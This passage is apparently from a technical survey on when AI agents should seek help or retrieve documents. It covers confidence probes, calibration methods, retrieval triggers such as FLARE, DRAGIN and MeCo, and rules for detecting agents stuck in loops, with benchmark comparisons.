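As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Alves and Vermeersch took the last layer's hidden state at the end of the answer, a list of 2,304 numbers, and fitted

confidence = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the list after standardization, w holds one learned weight per number, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. They fitted the weights on about 75,000 answers that a program had graded as right or wrong. The fitting took under two minutes, after six GPU-hours to generate the answers and hidden states.

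The probe had the best AUROC in the study, 0.88, but about 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a given passage. A wrong answer there is a misreading, whereas a search trigger has to detect missing knowledge. On the 164 test questions without a passage, the probe's AUROC was 0.62, and the sample was too small to show whether the probe was better or worse than the other scores.

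Farquhar and colleagues instead found that their trained probe performed well below semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from another dataset. Alves and Vermeersch left sampling methods out of their comparison because of the computation they require, so it is unclear whether a probe with plenty of training data would beat semantic entropy.

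### From a raw score to a probability

An answer with a token score of 0.76 does not necessarily have a 76% chance of being right. To find out what the score means, a developer runs the agent on held-out questions with known answers, which played no part in building the score, and fits a curve from score to accuracy. Two common curves are

temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

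where c is the raw confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the held-out data determine T, a and b. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. When the raw scores of all the answer options are available, as with multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling divides those scores by T before turning them into probabilities.

Temperature scaling always leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged, so it cannot bring a stated confidence of 90% below 50%, even if such answers are right only 30% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it adds the constant b. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested both methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On questions about obscure facts, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the stated confidence from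 0.57 to 0.30, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01. On a multiple-choice exam where the model was less overconfident, both methods worked about equally well. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling sometimes increased the error on code-revision tasks, by up to 0.18.

Both curves normally keep the answers in the same order, so neither improves the AUROC. A low calibration error can therefore hide a useless score, as Alves and Vermeersch's results show:

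| Score | AUROC | ECE before rescaling | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Separate call to grade the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

The last column shows the largest share of answers the agent could keep without help if 95% of the kept answers had to be right. Verbalized confidence had one of the lowest calibration errors because the model was right about 80% of the time and mostly stated confidence near 80%. Yet no threshold on it could select a group of answers that was 95% accurate. The probe's scores were much too low, but Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Developers should therefore choose a score by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and fix its calibration afterward.

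AUROC alone is not a sufficient guide either. The probe's AUROC was only 0.08 higher than the token log-probability's, but the probe could keep four times as many answers at 95% accuracy. Meeting a strict accuracy target depends on having few errors among the highest-scoring answers, while AUROC averages over the whole range of scores.

### Choosing the threshold

If the developer knows the costs, the expected-score rule gives the threshold, such as the 0.75 in the earlier example. The assistant's raw score of 0.76 is just above that threshold, so the agent would not ask for help. But if Platt scaling on held-out data gives a = 1.5 and b = −1.3, a score of 0.76 corresponds to a 60% chance of being right, and the agent should ask. Raising the threshold on the raw scores to 0.83 would produce the same decisions. Rescaling is more convenient when costs differ between questions or helpers, because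 one fitted curve works for every threshold.

When the threshold is set to fit a budget, the scores only need to rank the questions well. If the firm can afford help on 200 questions in every 1,000, the developer sorts the scores from 1,000 held-out questions and puts the threshold just above the 200th lowest. If later questions are harder than the held-out ones, more scores will fall below the threshold and the agent will overspend.

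Alves and Vermeersch instead set a target for the accuracy of the answers the agent keeps. At a 95% target, the probe sent 38% of answers to a human reviewer. About 43% of those were wrong, so 57% were false triggers. The target is an average over all kept answers. Answers just above the threshold are less reliable than that average, so some may be worth sending for help even when the target is met.

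All of these methods assume that the helper is equally good at every question. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes this assumption for an agent that can call a larger model. The researchers calibrate both models on held-out questions, group the questions by the small model's confidence, and compute how much more confident the large model is, on average, in each group. The system calls the large model only in the groups where that gap is widest. If the large model also does poorly when the small model's confidence is very low, those questions stay with the small model. But the method treats all questions in a group alike, so it would not distinguish a question about the competitor's list price from one about its unpublished headcount if the agent were equally unsure of both.

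### The Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent, an early design

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) combines these parts into a complete agent, UALA, which is now mainly of historical interest. The agent first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again. If the new answer is also too uncertain, it asks a person. The researchers simulated this person by supplying the correct answer.

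The threshold is the 90th percentile of the model's uncertainty on the questions it answered correctly in a set of 500 training questions. If new questions resemble the training questions, about 10% of correct answers will trigger the tool unnecessarily. But the calculation uses no wrong answers, so it doesn't control how many errors the trigger catches.

These were the results without human help for GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page:

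| Method | Exactly correct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 34.8% | 0 |
| Use tools on every question | 32.0% | 2,114 |
| Majority vote over nine sampled answers | 39.4% | 0 |
| UALA, uncertainty from one answer | 38.2% | 403 |
| UALA, uncertainty from nine more samples | 39.8% | 1,183 |

Using tools on every question was worse than using none, so part of UALA's gain came from avoiding a poor tool. A majority vote without any tool did about as well. The version with nine more samples generated about 460,000 tokens, compared with 308,000 for the agent that always used tools.

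For answers of several tokens, the published formula rescales the token probabilities so that they add up to 1, then computes −Σ z ln z over the rescaled values z. Rescaling makes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 identical to probabilities of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.08, so both sets give about 1.09. For an answer of n tokens, the score is at most ln n and usually close to it, so it largely measures length. One alternative that Han and colleagues tried equals exactly ln n, and it performed just as well, with 38.2% correct and 406 tool calls. On HotpotQA, the trigger may have worked mostly because long answers were more often wrong. Lin and colleagues warn that answer length confounds many evaluations of uncertainty scores.

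The evidence is better for yes-or-no questions, where UALA used the probability of the single answer token. GPT-3.5 got 57.6% right from memory, 55.5% with tools on every question and 65.5% with UALA. But on multiple-choice questions, UALA reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 64.7% to 56.7%, because the model often ended a failed search with no answer. When the agent gave its original answer in those cases, accuracy rose to 69.8%.

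Han and colleagues also tried verbalized confidence as the signal. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased tool calls from 97 to 1,109 and lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 34.4%.

### MeCo, a trigger that reads hidden states

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a trigger that prompts the model to output whether it needs a tool and uses a probe to check the reply.

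The training data for the probe came from a commercial model, which wrote user requests, each with a reply that said "Yes" or "No" on whether the request needed a tool and briefly explained why. An open model then processed each reply twice, once under a prompt describing an assistant with strong "meta-cognition", constantly aware of its limitations, and once under a prompt describing an assistant with weak meta-cognition. The hidden states from one prompt were subtracted from those from the other. The probe is the direction along which these differences varied most, found by principal component analysis. Fewer than ten requests were enough, because every token of a reply supplies a training pair.

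The model begins its reply with "Yes" or "No", and MeCo measures how far the hidden state at that word, taken from one layer near the output, lies along the probe's direction. Correct "Yes" replies tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "No" replies tend to score lower than incorrect ones. MeCo therefore uses a separate threshold for each word, fitted on validation data, and overrides a "Yes" that scores below its threshold or a "No" that scores above its threshold.

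The researchers compared MeCo with the model's unaided reply and with a simpler trigger that puts a fitted threshold on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The figures show how often Llama 3 8B made the correct decision on Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 requests:

| Setting | Unaided reply | Probability of "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Prompt with reasons and five examples | 61.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
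| Short prompt, after fine-tuning | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

MeCo helped most with the short prompt. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples helped more than the probe did, but it made the model worse at some tasks unlike those examples. On a separate test of when to retrieve documents, the unaided model was right 63% of the time, the simpler trigger 75% and MeCo 76%, so the simpler trigger achieved nearly all of the gain without using hidden states.

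On held-out examples, the probe told the strong prompt from the weak one almost perfectly. This shows that it can detect which instruction the model received, but not whether the model can handle a request. The benchmark labels are also questionable. One example in the longer prompt, taken unchanged from Metatool, gives "No" as the correct decision for "How's the weather in London right now?" Li and colleagues measured only the decision, so their results do not show whether the tool would have improved the final answer.

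### When the task or the model changes

A threshold set on one kind of question can be less accurate on another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds to catch a chosen share of errors and measured how far the actual share on new questions was from the target. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, P(True) missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold came from other trivia questions, and by 25.5 points when it came from math problems. Semantic entropy's average miss rose less, from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

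A threshold applied to new data can be too loose or too strict. When Alves and Vermeersch moved their probe to six new datasets with its threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers it kept fell from 95% to 88%, so an agent using it would have asked for help too rarely. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set on one multiple-choice exam were so strict on another that two of the models kept no answers, and an agent using either model with those thresholds would ask for help every time.

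Choosing a new threshold recovers only part of the lost performance. Even when Alves and Vermeersch chose the best threshold for the new datasets, the probe could keep only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, a third of the original share. The model was right less often on those datasets (65%, down from 81%), and the probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.88 to 0.83. Thresholds can transfer better between closely related tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between two benchmarks of long factual answers, and error rates stayed roughly in line with the targets.

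Changes to the prompt can also affect how well confidence scores work. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most scores, but an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made many of them worse at detecting errors. Scores based on agreement among samples were less affected. A company that adds such an instruction to make its assistant sound more decisive could weaken its trigger without noticing.

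A new model needs new held-out data, even if the task stays the same. A probe has to be retrained, because its weights were trained on the hidden states of one network. Scores that use only text or token probabilities will still look plausible after the switch, which makes an outdated threshold easier to overlook.

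## Do confidence triggers improve decisions about when to search?

Researchers have tested confidence triggers most thoroughly on single questions, where the system chooses once whether to answer from memory or retrieve documents first. There, systems with triggers usually match or slightly beat those that always retrieve, but they fall well short of what the best possible choices would achieve. Much of the improvement in published systems comes from better searches rather than better decisions about when to search.

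The usual design works like the first stage of UALA. The model drafts an answer from memory, and the system keeps it if the answer's confidence score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system retrieves a few passages, often three to five, and the model answers again with them in the prompt.

A confidence trigger is more accurate than constant retrieval if retrieval would spoil more of the skipped answers than it would fix. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, retrieval would fix 140 wrong answers (recoveries) and spoil 90 right ones (disruptions). Always retrieving would add 50 right answers compared with never retrieving. A trigger that skips 200 questions, including 30 of the disruptions and 10 of the recoveries, would add 70. If the skipped questions contain more recoveries than disruptions, the trigger can save money but loses accuracy. If retrieval never does harm, no trigger can be more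 accurate than always retrieving.

### FLARE and DRAGIN: searching in mid-answer

Two early systems apply a trigger repeatedly while the model writes a long answer. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, drafts one sentence at a time and keeps it unless any token's probability is below a threshold. In that case, FLARE turns the draft into a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its prompt.

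A wrong guess in the query could retrieve misleading documents, so FLARE removes the improbable words or replaces them with a question. In one example, the model drafts a sentence saying Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and the query becomes "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

With a GPT-3.5 model, FLARE got 51.0% of two-step Wikipedia questions exactly right, compared with 39.4% for a single retrieval at the start and 28.2% for no retrieval. The query seems to have mattered more than the trigger. When Jiang and colleagues retrieved documents for every sentence, accuracy was 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with a draft of the next one. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions stopped rising once about 60% of sentences triggered a search, and accuracy on yes-or-no commonsense questions fell when more than half did.

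FLARE can search because of an improbable word that hardly matters. DRAGIN, from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), tries to avoid this by scoring each token as

score = H × a × s

where H is the token's entropy, a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives it (a measure of how much the later text draws on it), and s is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. When a score exceeds the threshold, DRAGIN cuts the text at that token and builds a query from the earlier words that received the most attention there. The model then continues from the cut with the retrieved documents. DRAGIN needs access to attention weights, so developers cannot use it with a model that returns only text.

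### 27 uncertainty measures on six datasets

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 27 general uncertainty measures with eight purpose-built methods. Besides FLARE and DRAGIN, these included:

- IRCoT, which retrieves after each sentence of reasoning until the model reaches an answer
- Adaptive-RAG, which uses a trained classifier to choose between no retrieval, one retrieval and several
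- SeaKR, which reads the model's internal states
- Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages and models

All of them used Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets ask for single facts, and three need several steps. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right answer. These are averages over the six datasets:

| Method | Correct | Searches per question | Model calls per question |
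|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 32.8% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always retrieve once | 38.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean token entropy | 39.2% | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Similarity among sampled answers | 39.4% | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Best of the 27 measures on each dataset | 39.9% | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| FLARE | 37.0% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Rowen (combined version) | 37.4% | 7.7 | 60.8 |
| SeaKR | 37.8% | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| IRCoT | 39.7% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
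| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Oracle | 47.1% | 0.67 | 1.7 |

The simple measures were about one point more accurate than constant retrieval and used roughly a fifth fewer searches. Most of the reduction came from the easier datasets. On trivia questions, the similarity measure triggered a search only 22% of the time, and accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 61.0% for constant retrieval. On the multi-step questions, it triggered a search almost every time. The call counts for this measure equal one draft plus one more answer per search, so they seem to omit the extra samples it needs.

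DRAGIN had the highest average accuracy of the real methods, but probably not because it chose better when to search. Its signal predicted whether the model could answer from memory with an average AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.68 for mean token entropy. On single-fact questions, DRAGIN was slightly less accurate than the similarity measure (48.1% against 49.2%). Its lead came from multi-step questions, where it could search several times and write a new query each time.

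The oracle's results come from a later version of the study, in which Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the oracle as having perfect knowledge of when retrieval is needed. On every dataset, its search rate equals the model's error rate when answering from memory, so it evidently searches whenever the draft is wrong, even if a search won't help. The accuracy figures imply that, for every 100 questions, retrieval corrected about 14 wrong answers and spoiled about 9 right ones. An oracle that searched only when retrieval would correct the answer could reach the same 47.1% accuracy with about 14 searches per 100 questions instead of 67. Even with the best measure chosen for each dataset in hindsight, the real triggers achieved less than a fifth of the oracle's gain over constant retrieval.

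The later version also includes 1,659 factual questions from users of a commercial system, with answers rated 0, 0.5 or 1 for usefulness. The average rating was 0.44 without retrieval and 0.74 with it. The oracle also averaged 0.74 but searched on only 48% of questions, so about half the searches were unnecessary. None of the tested triggers could identify that half. Triggering searches by mean token entropy gave an average of 0.60 with searches on 42% of questions, compared with about 0.57 expected from choosing the same number of questions at random.

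### Decide Then Retrieve

*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines a trigger with a better search. The system searches when the draft's mean negative log-likelihood is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, it searches unless the tokens have an average probability of at least about 99.9%. When it searches, the model first writes a short passage that might answer the question. The system then searches once with the question and once with this passage, and selects documents that are close to both.

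The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on five datasets, with the share of questions that triggered a search in parentheses:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 22.8% (0%) | 31.9% (0%) |
| Always retrieve, ordinary search | 35.8% (100%) | 38.8% (100%) |
| Always retrieve, improved search | 37.8% (100%) | 39.8% (100%) |
| Trigger at 0.001, improved search | 37.9% (92%) | 40.3% (84%) |
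| Trigger at 0.005, improved search | 37.8% (87%) | 40.5% (75%) |
| Trigger at 0.01, improved search | 37.8% (84%) | 40.3% (71%) |

For the smaller model, nearly all of the gain over ordinary retrieval came from the improved search. The trigger avoided up to 16% of searches without lowering accuracy. It was more useful for the larger model, which gets more questions right on its own and so has more correct answers that bad documents can turn wrong. With the trigger, the larger model got 67.2% of trivia questions right while searching on 54% of them, compared with 64.6% when it always searched.

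Chen and colleagues' threshold curves show that the risk of failure and the benefit of retrieval rose together on these datasets, which is why a trigger can work. As the threshold rose, more questions skipped retrieval and the accuracy of the unaided answers fell steadily. Retrieval hurt accuracy on the questions where the model was most certain, and its benefit grew as uncertainty increased. At a given level of uncertainty, better search produced a larger benefit. A developer who upgrades the search engine should therefore make the trigger fire more often, as the expected-score rule also implies.

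### BeyondUncertainty

Many commercial models return only text, so verbalized confidence is the easiest signal to obtain from them. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested it in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, using a system called BeyondUncertainty and 3,000 questions from the six datasets that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. They fixed each model's confidence threshold before the test, using separate questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash searched when their stated confidence was below 1.0, and Claude Sonnet 5 searched when it was below 0.9.

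They scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words with the correct answer and is 1 for a perfect match:

| Policy | Mean F1 | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 100% |
| Retrieve on the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 79% |
| BeyondUncertainty | 0.483 | 79% |
| Better of never and always retrieving, chosen in hindsight | 0.523 | – |

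The trigger's advantage of 0.016 over constant retrieval is weak evidence of good timing. With the trigger, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions, almost the same as constant retrieval, yet its F1 also rose by 0.016. On one dataset it searched on every question and still gained 0.015. Something other than skipped searches must explain that gain, perhaps random variation between runs. The comparison with searching at random has the same problem, because it reuses answers from the runs that never or always retrieved. After correction for multiple tests, BeyondUncertainty was significantly better than constant retrieval in two of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly worse in one.

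Sah and colleagues also measured how well low confidence predicted which answers retrieval would improve, and found an AUROC of 0.63, modestly better than chance. The trigger retrieved 20% fewer passages than constant retrieval but used 28% more tokens, because every question needed a draft with a confidence score. The trigger would save money only if searches were expensive relative to tokens.

### Cheaper alternatives and irrelevant documents

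A system can also save money without a trigger by reading fewer passages on every question, or by searching on a random share of them. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared confidence triggers with the best policy of this kind under the same limit on passages per question. When the limit averaged half a passage per question, the trigger did better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Confidence is therefore useful for choosing when to search if the system can't afford to search on every question.

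With a limit of one passage or more, the result depended on the quality of the documents. Dong and colleagues tested the same trivia questions with small sets of prepared passages, which usually contained the answer, and with a search of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages:

| Model and source | Correct from memory | Correct with five passages | Recoveries | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prepared passages | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
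| Qwen3 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

With prepared passages, the trigger added at most about one point, and reading two or three passages on every question worked as well or better. With Wikipedia, it added about five points for the 8B model by keeping bad documents from changing right answers. The 32B model did better with no retrieval than with constant retrieval, and using the trigger was only about a point better than no retrieval. A large gain from a trigger may therefore indicate a poor search engine, and improving the search could help more than tuning the threshold.

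In these tests, writing a draft also took nearly as long as answering with one retrieved passage. If a draft takes 90% as long and the search itself is instant, the trigger saves time only when it retrieves on fewer than 10% of questions. With slow web searches, the trigger would still save time at higher retrieval rates.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguity

A single confidence score cannot show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question is ambiguous. Suppose five of ten sampled answers give a competitor's revenue as $40 million and the other five give $44 million. The model may be guessing, or one figure may be for the fiscal year and the other for the calendar year. The semantic entropy is the same in both cases, but a search should help only if the model is guessing.

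*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with two. The first estimates how often a fact appeared in the model's training data, and a low count would trigger a search. The second estimates the entropy of the competing versions of the fact, and a high value would trigger more reasoning. Small probes would predict both scores from the model's hidden states before it answers.

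Dey and colleagues use football coaches as examples. The coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, may hardly appear in the training data, so the model has to look the name up. Chelsea's coaches appear often, but there have been several. If the data named four of them 400, 300, 200 and 100 times, the entropy of that distribution would be 1.28 nats. Dey and colleagues argue that the model can list the names it remembers and reason about which is the most recent.

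The preliminary experiment did not test this idea, because it triggered retrieval with semantic entropy and another existing score rather than the two probes. Triggering retrieval with semantic entropy beat constant retrieval by 3.3% with Llama 2 7B. This result supports using ordinary confidence triggers, but not separating the two causes.

The rule that a model should search only when it lacks knowledge also seems too strict. It suits ambiguous requests, but when a model has learned conflicting versions of a fact that changes over time, it can at best use reasoning to identify the latest version in its training data. If Chelsea has since hired someone else, the model can find the new name only by searching.

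### Confident errors and outdated facts

Facts that changed after training are hard to detect with any confidence score. If thousands of documents named the same chief executive, the model will probably give that name with high token probabilities and repeat it in every sample, even if she left last month. Held-out questions with old answers won't reveal this kind of error, so the benchmarks above, which use fixed answers, are poor evidence about it. For prices, office holders and other facts that change, searching regardless of confidence is probably safer.

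Models can also be confidently wrong about facts that haven't changed. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) tested P(True) on answers from a system that had already retrieved documents. The AUROC was 0.72 to 0.77 on versions of HotpotQA, but 0.49 to 0.58 on another multi-step dataset, where the model rated wrong answers as plausible. Agreement among samples did not rank those errors well either, so a trigger for a second search based on either signal would miss many of them.

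Specialist medicine is another difficult case. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested Qwen2.5 32B on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | Correct from memory | Correct with retrieval | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
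| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence worked well where retrieval made little difference, but failed where retrieval helped most. Five newer models from 2026 each answered 200 specialist questions and stated their confidence. They got 31% to 58% right, and their confidence scores had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61. Higher accuracy did not reliably come with better confidence scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, got 96% of the licensing questions right, but its AUROC on them was only 0.54.

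An AUROC near 0.5 does not necessarily lead to poor search decisions. When a model is right on only 15% of questions, a calibrated score would be low on all of them, so the trigger would search every time. Always searching was also the best policy She and colleagues found for the specialist questions. A threshold set on easier questions is a greater danger because it could let many wrong answers through without a search. She and colleagues recommend constant retrieval in high-stakes medicine when nobody has checked calibration on the relevant questions. The small loss on the health and biology questions suggests that this precaution has little downside.

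Sometimes a trigger can barely improve results. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tested a trigger based on the probability of the model's answer, using a task where the answers depend heavily on retrieved text. The trigger failed to meet success criteria set in advance on all four model families. Even perfect choices would have barely improved a related system for routing questions.

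### Thresholds on new questions and models

A confidence threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. At the same threshold of 1.0, BeyondUncertainty searched on 98.5% of questions with GPT-5.5 and on 62.8% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, because GPT-5.5 almost never stated complete confidence. Fixing the threshold before the test makes the evaluation fair, but doesn't guarantee that it will suit every kind of question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Gemini retrieved documents for only 45% of questions, and its F1 was 0.368, compared with 0.415 for retrieving on every question.

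When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained triggers on one dataset and applied them to another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The number of searches changed much more, and usually rose. A threshold can fail without much loss of accuracy, because a trigger that fires on every question is as accurate as constant retrieval. Developers should therefore track the search rate as well as accuracy. On the commercial users' questions, the search rate ranged from 1% with one measure to 99% with another.

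## Are repeated failures a reliable sign that an agent is stuck?

On a longer task, a trigger can monitor the agent's trajectory instead of a confidence score, and call for help when the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. Such a trigger needs no calibration or access to the model's internals. It is reliable when an agent mainly fails by going in circles, and much less so when the agent fails in other ways. It also can't prevent an irreversible mistake.

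### Rules for detecting a stuck agent

Developers use several rules, each with its own blind spot:

| Rule | Fires when | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | The agent makes the same call with the same arguments k times | Fires when the agent reruns tests after fixing code |
| Repeated call and result | The same call also returns the same result | Misses loops if each result has a new timestamp |
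| Repeated action in the same state | The agent picks an action it has already taken k times in an identical situation | Overlooks changes that the program doesn't track |
| Stagnant reasoning | Consecutive pieces of reasoning are nearly identical | Misses an old plan in new words |
| No change of state | Nothing the program tracks has changed for k steps | Fires while the agent is reading documents |
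| Step limit | The agent has taken a fixed number of steps | Fires late, and on long tasks that are going well |

Repeating a call is often sensible once something has changed. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent counts groups of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. Searching again makes sense after marking a server, because the search will then return a different one. In one run, the model Qwen3 8B searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time. But about 30% of this model's repeated calls returned new information, and a rule based only on the calls would wrongly count those as loops.

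Some repetition is sensible even when nothing has changed. An agent waiting for a long computation may check its status five times and read "still running" each time. A developer can exempt such calls from the repetition count.

Systems also differ in how many repeats they require and how they count them. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns the model and skips the call if it finds three identical calls among the last 20. Its developers added this rule because their step limits took effect too late. The system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) waits for five identical calls in a row, and any different call resets the count. Such a rule never fires on an agent that alternates between two actions, a pattern that *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) lists as one of the two main types of loop.

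None of these counts will detect an agent that rewords the same failing search. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether one group of steps repeats the previous group without visible progress. This can catch reworded loops, but every check requires a model call and the judge can be wrong. Some products instead instruct the agent itself to ask for advice when an error keeps recurring.

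### How common loops are, and how often they end in failure

Several governments' AI institutes tested two open models, called E and F, on cybersecurity puzzles. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Model E made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F in 12.4%. They also measured stagnant reasoning, defined as a Jaccard similarity above 75% between consecutive steps. (Jaccard similarity is usually the fraction of the distinct words in two texts that appear in both.) Model E's reasoning stagnated in 55.3% of runs and Model F's in 3.6%. At least 26% of Model E's runs therefore had stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row, and a trigger that only counts identical calls would miss those runs.

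Model F looped less than Model E, partly because it gave up more often. It abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. A loop detector doesn't help when a model quits instead of looping, but an explicit decision to quit is easy to use as a trigger for seeking help.

On the harder of the two benchmarks, Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of failed runs. Doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate, so reaching it was a sign that the agent was stuck rather than short of tokens. Failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones averaged 28, so a step limit set well below the maximum could probably catch many failing runs and still let most successful ones finish.

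A single repeat is weak evidence. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of web agents' runs included the same action twice in a row, even before the researchers disturbed the websites. Chen and colleagues counted a run as looping if it had even one repeated call with the same result. Such runs failed more often in all six models they compared:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
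|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Qwen3 8B also failed most of the runs in which it didn't loop. If about 57% of its runs looped, as they did on a related set of tasks, the AUROC of this signal is only about 0.62. Gemini 3.6 Flash recovered on its own in 59% of its looping runs, so most of its calls for help at the first repeat would be false triggers. Waiting for a second or third repeat would presumably reduce false triggers.

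Loops are also partly a symptom of other problems. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the action that continued it. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised the success rate of larger Qwen3 models by about 7 percentage points.

### Why a warning may not break the loop

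Before setting an agent up to seek outside help, a developer might tell it to stop repeating itself. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic data analysis, a prompt like this ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. But that agent tended to loop because it didn't recognize that it had finished, so the prompt only had to make it write a summary. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, where the agent still had work to do, prompting Qwen3 8B to reflect when it was stuck left its success rate at 24.3%, and blocking duplicate calls left it at 25.3%.

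Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, proposes an explanation for small models. Agents normally keep a failed call and its error message in the context so that the model can learn from them. But language models also tend to copy text that they have just read. Gumaan measured the net effect as

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the failure) − log P(failed call, after the failure)

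where P is the probability that the model writes that call next. A positive gain means that the record of the failure discourages a repeat. The average gain was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

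Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." About 83% of the effect remained, so the presence of the call mattered far more than the wording of the error. An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability of a repeat.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters then worked through 24 office tasks, always choosing the most likely next token:

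| Treatment of a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Shown with its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Shown, with an instruction not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced by a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted | 80% | 33% |
| Shown, but with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

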